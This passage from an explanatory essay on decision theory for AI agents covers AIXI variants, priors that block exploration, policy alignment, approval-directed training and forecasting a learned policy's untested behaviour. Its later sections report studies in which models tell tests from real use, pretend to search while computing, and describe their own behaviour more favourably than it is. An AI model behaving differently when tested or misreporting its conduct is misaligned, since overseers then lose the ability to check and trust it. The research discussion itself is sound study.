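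The positive theorem covers only predictions about acts that the agent actually takes, which is a serious limitation for an agent with untried options. An agent that always sends 1 will learn that sending 1 yields a reward of 1, but the theorem guarantees nothing about what the agent expects from sending 0.

### The next act or the whole policy

Joint AIXI conditions on the act it is about to take, but not on what it intends to do later. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* calls this approach *action-evidential*. A *policy-evidential* agent conditions on its entire future policy, including what it would do in situations that will probably never arise. Both theories require every act to have positive probability, and a universal mixture ensures this.

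In a simplified version of the paper's example, an agent has a 20 per cent chance of carrying a parasite that will make it ill tonight, a loss of 10. A doctor could remove the parasite today at a loss of 1, and carriers are as likely as anyone else to see the doctor. Tomorrow the agent will have a chance to pet a kitten but will decline because it is busy. Carriers pet kittens 90 per cent of the time, and non-carriers do so 10 per cent of the time.

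The action-evidential agent expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it doesn't see the doctor, so it pays. The policy-evidential agent already counts tomorrow's refusal as evidence, which lowers its probability of having the parasite to (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.027. It therefore expects to lose only 0.27 and doesn't pay. CDT does not split into two versions like this, because it treats an act as set from outside, and such an act is no evidence about its causes, whether it happens today or tomorrow.

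Neither the two evidential theories nor CDT does best in all the paper's cases. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box first, both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they know they would take both boxes once they saw what was inside. In another version, a CDT agent pays $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes, as long as it can sign before the prediction. The evidential agents take one box without paying for a contract.

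The policy-evidential theory is particularly hard to apply when options are untried. It requires the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the agent's behaviour in every situation the policy covers, and the agent may never have faced most of those situations.

### Predicting one's own later choices

An agent could instead plan only its next act and predict its later ones. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. It has one mixture over environments, which it updates on its observations, and another over the policies it might be following, which it updates on its acts. For each available act, it calculates the reward it should expect if it takes that act and then behaves as it predicts it will. It then takes the act with the highest expected reward.

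The agent's current act is evidence here too, but only about the agent. For example, someone who skips one training session is more likely to skip the next. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that an equation in the original paper leaves out the update on the latest act. Taken literally, the equation would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, which they think was unintended.

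Self-AIXI's choices therefore depend on the probabilities it assigns to its own later acts, even when it knows exactly what those acts would lead to. Suppose staying put is worth 0.4, and behind a door are two levers, one worth 1 and the other 0. AIXI plans both steps, so it values the door at 1 and goes through. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 30 per cent chance of pulling the good lever, it values the door at 0.3 and stays. It would have pulled the good lever, but it may never find that out. It could still come to open the door if it learned from its choices elsewhere that it usually takes the better option.

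Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. They assumed that the agent's mixture of policies includes its own policy, but did not construct a mixture for which this is true. Doing so is difficult because the policy depends on the agent's predictions of itself, and a program could query such a prediction and do the opposite. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including ones that query the same device. Its answers are consistent with one another, much as the man in Damascus settles on a probability that gives him no reason to change it. The original proof also relies on a further assumption, which Wyeth and colleagues do not address and which nobody has shown to hold for any pair of mixtures.

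*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the unproved assumptions by having Self-AIXI explore at random a small fraction of the time, and proves that the agent then comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run. Such an agent would eventually go through the door and see what it does there. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn a correct model of the world.

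### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world, so its act can't tell it anything about a twin. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, put the two back together. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's acts and its observations. As in joint AIXI, the agent updates on both and conditions on its next act. The framework has two main requirements:

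- The mixture must give every history a positive probability. This is easy to arrange, for example by including one universe in which everything happens at random.
- The mixture must give positive weight to the actual universe, with the agent in it. Joint AIXI fails this requirement because none of its programs describes its own behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues meet the second requirement both with reflective oracles and with a new predictor whose hypotheses can query the predictor itself. They show that the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations then converge on the truth along the history that actually happens.

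They also prove that if the prior treats the agent's policy as independent of the rest of the universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that takes its actions as given, because its actions then provide no evidence about anything outside it. But a universal prior never treats them as independent, because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs.

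The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent cares only about the current round. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy, but 1 less against an unrelated player, whatever that player does. So an agent should cooperate once its probability of facing a copy exceeds one half.

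Suppose the probability that the two agents are copies starts at 0.2. Both defect, and each round in which they make the same choice is evidence for this. With invented figures for how unrelated players behave, the probability changes as follows.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that an unrelated player would have defected in all of them | Probability of facing a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
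| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Both agents therefore cooperate in the fourth round. Neither has cooperated before or seen the other do so, so each has correctly predicted the result of cooperating from a record of only defections. But under a prior in which at least a quarter of unrelated players defect forever, the probability that the other player is a copy never passes one half, and the agents never cooperate.

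An agent that takes its acts as given will also cooperate with its twin if it gives enough weight to a false model of its environment, in which its own choice causes its opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues think their agent's reason for cooperating is easier to justify, since two agents really can be alike.

Convergence along the actual history does not settle what the agent believes about other acts. Once it is certain that both players will cooperate, the probability that it defects is zero, and its prediction for defecting is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define this prediction by taking the limit of beliefs that still allow a small chance of defection. If that chance is of both players defecting, the agent expects the other player to defect when it does, so it cooperates. If that chance is of the agent alone defecting, it expects a payoff of 3 from defecting. Both sets of beliefs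 approach certainty that both players cooperate, so the observed history is not evidence for one over the other.

The problem is worse when the agent is also unsure what rewards its actions would bring. In that case, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour can be a best response to beliefs that fit everything the agent sees. The agent only has to believe that every departure from that behaviour would be disastrous.

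### Priors that forbid exploration

Leike and Hutter show that such beliefs can come from a universal prior. They take an ordinary universal mixture and any computable policy, however foolish. They add a *hell* environment, which behaves just like the ordinary mixture until the agent first departs from the policy, then gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives hell a weight of one half and multiplies the ordinary mixture by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. This prior is still universal because every hypothesis keeps a positive weight.

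Let ε be 0.1. Hell then has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so its probability is 10/11. While the agent follows the policy, hell and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change that ratio. Departing from the policy leads to hell with probability 10/11 and earns at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from the policy, it will never try another option, even one that would earn 1, and so it never learns whether departing is disastrous.

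In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A prior of this kind can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get about half right. The prior has this effect only if AIXI takes later rewards into account. If it considers just the next reward, it learns to predict the digits.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes every policy look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifespan. Every program begins with a string of random digits that scrambles the agent's acts before they reach the environment, so the probability of each reward is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

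Priors like these are hard to exclude as unnatural. A universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and the languages behind these two are certainly contrived. But with ε at 0.1, programs from the ordinary language need only about 4 extra bits to run in the language behind the hell prior. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations in both directions between a candidate language and some standard one, but note that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard.

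The choice of language matters much less for pure prediction than for AIXI. When a universal mixture predicts a computable sequence of digits, changing the language adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor sees the next digit whatever it expected. AIXI, by contrast, sees the result of an act only if it takes that act. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior.

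An agent can avoid staying stuck by exploring more than is optimal under its prior. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. With ε at 0.1, it would ignore the threat of hell about one time in eleven, which is useful if the threat is imaginary but very harmful if it is real.

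A less contrived change of language would be enough to mislead the agent with the two levers. If the program in which both levers pay took 12 bits and the one in which only the left lever pays took 10, the probability that the right lever pays would be 0.2 instead of 0.8. Both priors are universal and fit the hundred pulls of the left lever equally well. A universal prior always gives the agent a probability for the right lever, but until the agent pulls that lever or learns about it in some other way, the probability is only as accurate as the assumptions built into the language.

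## What a developer's predictions of a learned policy change

An agent that has never pulled a lever has to judge it by the prior it started with. If the agent is an AI system, its developer can also form her own view of what it will do in a situation it has never met. Suppose she has trained a system to run a dam with an emergency spillway that nobody has ever opened, and one spring the water rises higher than it did anywhere in the training data. The system's *learned policy*, the rule for choosing acts that training produced, covers this situation, but she can't simply read it from the numbers that encode it. She has to estimate how likely the system is to open the spillway, and what would happen to the valley if it did.

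The developer can use her estimates as a standard for what the system ought to do, or build them into the rewards used to train it. Once she publishes a forecast, the farmers downstream and the system can both act on it.

### Judging the system by the developer's beliefs

A system might learn what its developer wants and then pursue it using its own beliefs, an approach known as *value learning*. Abram Demski argues in *Policy Alignment* that such a system could still act against her wishes, even if it had learned her utility function perfectly. He suggests a different standard. Let e be the system's epistemic state, which includes everything it has observed. The system should take the act a with the highest value of

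Σ P_H(s | the system takes a when in e) · U_H(s), summed over every possible state of the world s,

where P_H and U_H are the human's probabilities and utilities. This is EDT's formula applied to someone else's act. (For a human who reasons causally, Demski would use a causal version.) A value learner also uses U_H, but with its own probabilities.

Suppose opening the spillway is worth 10 if the concrete holds and −50 if it gives way, and keeping it shut is worth 0. The system is 90 per cent confident that the concrete will hold, so it values opening at (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4. The developer knows that the system is confident but doesn't trust it on this subject. She puts the chance at 40 per cent, so she values opening at (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 50) = −26. If there is no time to investigate, a value learner opens the spillway and a policy-aligned system keeps it shut. Demski thinks the policy-aligned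 system does the right thing in cases like this. This view is persuasive when nobody has tried the option, because the developer has no record she could use to check whether the system's confidence is justified.

A commenter objects that a system that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would rather it didn't. Demski replies that the answer depends on why the owner objects. If she thinks the system is well calibrated about lotteries, she will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever it is confident, so the system will buy one. If she has good reason to think it is often wrong, she has no reason to want the ticket. The standard therefore lets the system use knowledge she lacks, provided she trusts it. But Demski concedes that the system can misjudge what she believes, and that she may be unable to understand some of its evidence.

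Another advantage of his standard is that the system doesn't have to separate her beliefs from her desires. Someone who takes no precautions against a danger may think it unlikely or may not care much about it, and no one can tell which from her choices alone.

Demski gives another example in which the system's extra knowledge is a handicap. An AI system can take all or half of the money in a box. A predictor called Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the system will take half, and $10 otherwise. The system's memory has contained a short proof of exactly what Omega does from the start, so a value learner already knows how much is in the box. Taking all of a known amount is better than taking half, so it takes everything and gets $10.

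A human who hasn't seen the proof still thinks that the amount depends on what the system does. If she believes Omega is right with probability q, she values the two acts at

half: 500q + 5(1 − q)

all: 10q + 1,000(1 − q)

and prefers half if q is above about 0.67. A policy-aligned system would then take half and get $500. (Demski writes that this system may well take all the money, but by his formula it would do so only if she had less confidence in Omega than that.)

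The commenter answers that a proof of what Omega does already settles what the system will do, so it has nothing left to choose. Without the proof in its prior, a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 too. Demski replies that the system may not recognise its own act in the proof, especially if Omega uses a different logic. He also thinks it is hard to remove the harmful knowledge from a prior while leaving enough for the system to understand its situation. He suggests the human's prior as the natural compromise, but that prior works only because the human does not know the proof. If she had read it and learned that the box contained $10, she would want the system to take all of it.

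The formula also makes her forecasts of the system matter in a way that Demski doesn't discuss. Suppose she is now sure that the concrete will hold, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that training has left the system with a fault. A sound system would open the spillway with probability 0.01, and the result would be worth 10. A faulty one would open it with probability 0.5 and then flood the valley, which is worth −50. Given that the system opens the spillway, the probability of a fault is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), or about 0.72, so she values opening at about −33. The causal version keeps the probability of a fault at 5 per cent, so opening is worth 7. A sound system that follows the evidential version will therefore keep the spillway shut, which confirms her belief that sound systems rarely open it. The agent threatened by a cosmic ray faced the same circularity, but here the developer's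 act probabilities create it.

### Building the developer's beliefs into rewards

A developer can score a system's acts and train it to seek high scores, instead of asking it to work out what she believes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory the resulting agent follows. An *approval-directed agent* chooses the act that it expects to earn the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by estimating how much utility it has achieved. If a is the act and o is what the overseer observes of the world, she can set the score at E[U | a, o], which Oesterheld calls using EDT, or at E[U | do(a), o], which he calls using CDT. The agent can also use either theory to predict its score, so the agent and the overseer may disagree.

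Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time. In one version, the overseer eventually counts the money and rewards the agent accordingly. An EDT agent then takes one box and a CDT agent takes both, as in the original problem. The overseer's own decision theory makes no difference, because once she has seen the money, she learns nothing more about it from the agent's act.

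In the other version, the money goes into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If the overseer uses EDT, she gives the agent a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's choice causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If the overseer uses CDT and thinks the box is full with probability q, she gives a score of 1,000,000q for taking one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for taking both, so even an EDT agent takes both.

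| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| EDT agent, EDT overseer | one box | one box |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | one box | both boxes |
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | both boxes | one box |
| CDT agent, CDT overseer | both boxes | both boxes |

Oesterheld proves that this pattern is general. The agent's decision theory determines its behaviour if the overseer's observations reveal the utility, and the overseer's theory determines it if she knows only which act the agent chose. The proof uses the *law of total expectation*, by which one's current estimate equals the average of one's possible estimates after seeing more evidence. When the observations reveal the utility, the agent's expected reward is therefore its own estimate of that utility.

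In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who accepts CDT and sees only the act cannot both score the agent accurately and teach it what she regards as the right choice. She agrees that E[U | a] is the most accurate estimate of what the agent has achieved, since someone who has taken both boxes probably did get only $1,000. But if she rewards the agent by that estimate, it will take one box, which she thinks is a mistake.

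The timing of the reward matters for the spillway too. If the developer scores "open" before any water moves, the system learns to act on her outcome model, including any mistakes in it. If she waits to see what happens, she can correct those mistakes, but only if the system opens the spillway. Oesterheld points out that an overseer who wants to make the decision-theoretic judgements herself must score acts before observing their results, which makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning.

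His analysis assumes that the agent chooses once, already has a model of the world and knows no more than the overseer. It does not establish which decision theory a real learning algorithm follows.

### When the world responds to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies what such algorithms learn when other people know the policy. It gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving comes out best. But if thousands of such cars drive carefully every day, people will learn that they can safely cut in front of them, which makes journeys slower and removes some of the safety benefit. Like the security guard's random thefts, the experiment shows the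 effect of an act but not of a policy.

Bell and colleagues represent such cases as *Newcomb-like decision processes*. In an ordinary decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the present state and the act. Here they can also depend on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. One box is therefore worth 10p on average and both are worth 10p + 5. Averaged over its own choices, the policy earns

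p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* algorithms, which estimate the value of each act from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a value-based algorithm settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, provided two conditions hold. The algorithm must almost always choose the act it rates highest in the long run, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles. Standard algorithms meet the second condition if they keep exploring every act and the environment's response varies smoothly with the policy.

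The reason is that an agent that explores will eventually discover any act better than those its policy takes, and switch to it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that nearly always takes one box will find on its exploratory rounds that taking both pays 5 more. It switches, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and the agent ends up with 5. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, although it is also the worst. The result would be different if the predictor foresaw every act, including exploratory ones, because the agent would then find the opaque box empty whenever it took both.

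An agent that never tries taking both boxes can do better. Bell and colleagues show that without endless exploration, a policy the algorithm settles on must meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition. An agent that has never taken both boxes has no estimate of that option's value that could lead it to abandon the better policy.

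A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In one version of Death in Damascus, the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death, who chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller does. Going to each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, earning 5 on average. But a game can have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. If an agent and its copy each get 2 when both choose a, 1 when both choose b and nothing otherwise, always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable.

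The algorithm may also never settle. If it always picks the act it rates highest, apart from occasional exploration, it can't settle on going to each city half the time. Agents kept moving between strategies in simulations of rock-paper-scissors where a win scored 1, a loss scored −10, and the opponent played with the same probabilities as the agent. A developer who predicted their behaviour from a single moment would soon be wrong.

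Always taking one box is the *ex ante optimal* policy, the one the agent would have wanted to commit to before facing the problem. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that for a causal decision theorist, which policy is optimal depends on when the agent commits. If the predictor used the agent's DNA, a commitment made after birth cannot affect the prediction. They therefore judge policies evidentially.

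Cooper and colleagues also examine a way for a CDT agent to reach the same policy. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the simulation. If it gives that possibility a probability of one half, one-boxing has an even chance of causing the predictor to put in the million and an even chance of losing $1,000, for an expected gain over two-boxing of $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. They prove that when other parts of the world respond smoothly enough to the agent's policy, there are always beliefs of this kind under which CDT allows the ex ante optimal policy. When the response has sudden jumps, there may be no reasonable beliefs that do this. The idea is less strange for an AI system than for a person, since developers run systems in simulated situations to decide what to do with them.

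### A predictor that reads the policy

An agent could also compare whole policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Such an agent can treat several hypotheses as possible without giving them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses.

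In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses p, its probability of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) predicts one-boxing with probability p, and a useless one (α = 0.5) does so half the time whatever p is. The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

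10 · [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

The expected reward changes linearly with p, the probability of taking one box, with a slope of 20α − 11, where α is the accuracy of the prediction. The agent should therefore always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if α is below it. At an accuracy of 0.75, for example, always taking one box earns $7.50 on average and always taking both earns $3.50. At each accuracy the researchers tried, the agent's average policy and reward over 1,000 rounds matched the best policy and its expected reward.

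This clearly shows that an agent which evaluates policies can avoid the trap that Bell and colleagues describe. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the prediction formula and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that maximised the expression above would have done equally well, whether or not it used infra-Bayesianism.

The worst-case rule does matter in another of their experiments, which has two arms to pull. One gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 per cent to be risky suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds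 were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall from the best policy of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

### What tests show about untested situations

So far the developer has already had her forecast, but in practice she has to get it from tests, and she may not be able to test the situations that worry her most. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI forecast the behaviour of new language models. They take real user conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply from each, and have the new model write one instead. They then count how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and check the forecast after release.

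The forecasts were compared with older tests built from difficult prompts, where such a comparison was possible. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the tests. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were more accurate where rates had changed substantially. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2.

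The method gives the new model a track record in situations that other models have already met, so it covers only the range of things earlier users did. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They warn that the forecasts may not hold if a new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from tested queries to the much larger number a model will receive after release, but that method also relies on past queries being representative of future ones.

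Testing an act can also be as dangerous as the act itself. A developer can't run an unreleased model on live computer systems to find out whether it will damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the systems' responses. Given the original conversation, a copy of the code and similar past responses, it produced results that another model could hardly tell from real ones. For the spillway, the developer would need an equally convincing simulation of a flood, but no one has a record of what the water would do.

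If the system can tell that it is in a test, the developer learns what its policy does in tests, which may differ from what it does in real use. Williams and colleagues report that a model asked to tell tests from real use identified at least 98.9 per cent of examples from traditional tests as tests and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of real conversations. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats whether test results carry over to real use as a property of the model, which it calls *evaluability*. The model's developers watch for statements by the model that it is being tested, but they caution that it may notice a test without saying so.

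Asking the system what it would do takes less effort, but the answers are poor evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 language models behaved in nine sets of tests, then asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, predictions based on a description of the situation scored 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the score to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" were just as accurate, at 0.28. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, at 0.53. The models also made themselves look better than they were, reporting lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

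Similar systems are often the best reference class for a new one, but not always. In one set of tests of how models applied a company's policies in long tasks, the models differed so much that the average of the others did not help predict any one model's results (−0.09). A developer who has never seen her system run a dam during a flood may learn a lot from how other systems answered questions, but very little from how they ran other dams.

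A forecaster trained on one system can do better. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to read a single piece of another model's reasoning and predict how often that model would give the same answer again, and which parts of the question its answer depended on. The forecaster beat two leading general-purpose models given the same reasoning. It also worked on new variants of a familiar kind of problem. But for a new kind of problem it needed further training on examples of that kind, which a developer doesn't have for a situation her system has never faced.

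### Forecasts that change the choice

The system doesn't see any of these forecasts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's choices with 99 per cent accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Researchers ask the machine what Bob, a rebellious subject, will do if they show him its prediction. If the machine gives an act a probability of at least 50 per cent, he doesn't do it, and otherwise he does. No probability it could show him would be right, however much information it had about him.

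A subject who responded less abruptly would be easier to predict. If the announced probability is p and the subject then acts with probability f(p), an accurate announcement is a *fixed point*, where f(p) = p. *Fixed points and free will* explains that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees one whenever f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the response jump. For example, someone who acts with probability 1 − p has a fixed point at one half. But as a commenter points out, a forecast of one half doesn't indicate which act the subject will choose.

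Even when an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster may have an incentive to announce a different one. Suppose the system opens the spillway with probability 0.2 + 0.5p when given a forecast of p. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, 0.4. A common penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the spillway opens and 0 if it stays shut. Announcing 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0 lowers the probability of opening to 0.2, and the average penalty is also 0.2. A forecaster who wants to minimise the average penalty will therefore announce that the spillway is certain to stay shut, even though it has a 20 per cent chance of opening.

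Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that rules which normally reward honesty generally fail in this way when forecasts influence events. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best announcement as close as one likes to a fixed point. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. A good scoring rule can therefore ensure a nearly honest forecast of whether the spillway will open, but not of how far.

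Forecasts can also reach a system through its training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and adding documents about misaligned AI made them behave worse. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. A published prediction that AI systems will misbehave could therefore help cause that misbehaviour, if enough such text entered the training data. Blandfort and Pawar found a related problem when they trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting themselves in narrow respects, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

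### Should the system adopt the forecast?

Suppose the developer tells the system that there is a 10 per cent chance it will open the spillway. Her forecast may be better than any it could make about itself. But, as Joyce said of act probabilities, a forecast is no reason to open the spillway or to keep it shut, unless something else depends on that forecast. (Bob, who enjoys defying predictions, is an exception.)

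The developer's forecast may affect, among other things, how the farmers respond. Suppose that they move their animals out of the valley if the forecast probability that the system will open the spillway is at least 50 per cent. Opening the spillway is worth 10 if the animals have gone and 0 if they are still there, and keeping it shut is worth 4. If the developer announces that the system will open the spillway, the farmers clear the valley and the system opens it. If she announces that it will stay shut, the animals stay and the system keeps it shut. Either forecast would be perfectly accurate, so she can't choose between them on accuracy. She should announce that the spillway will open, because that forecast leads to the better result.

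As with the benefactor in Damascus, a CDT system that knows only that the developer predicts it perfectly may open the spillway or keep it shut, depending on its starting probability. An EDT system opens it whatever that probability is, which is also the ex ante optimal policy. If the CDT system adopted a forecast of 10 per cent from earlier tests, it would value opening at 0.1 × 10 = 1 and keep the spillway shut. The pessimistic forecast would then come true because the system had adopted it, and the system would lose 6.

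The forecast can also contain evidence about the system itself. The developer may have tested a hundred systems with the same training and found a fault that none of them could detect. The system should take this evidence seriously, but a single probability for an act is the wrong way to convey it. The climber needed to know how much more likely she was to attempt the rock face if she was reckless, and she couldn't work that out from her overall probability of attempting it. Likewise, the system can't infer from a 10 per cent forecast for opening the spillway whether doing so would be a sign of a fault. It would need to know how often sound systems open the spillway and how often faulty ones do.
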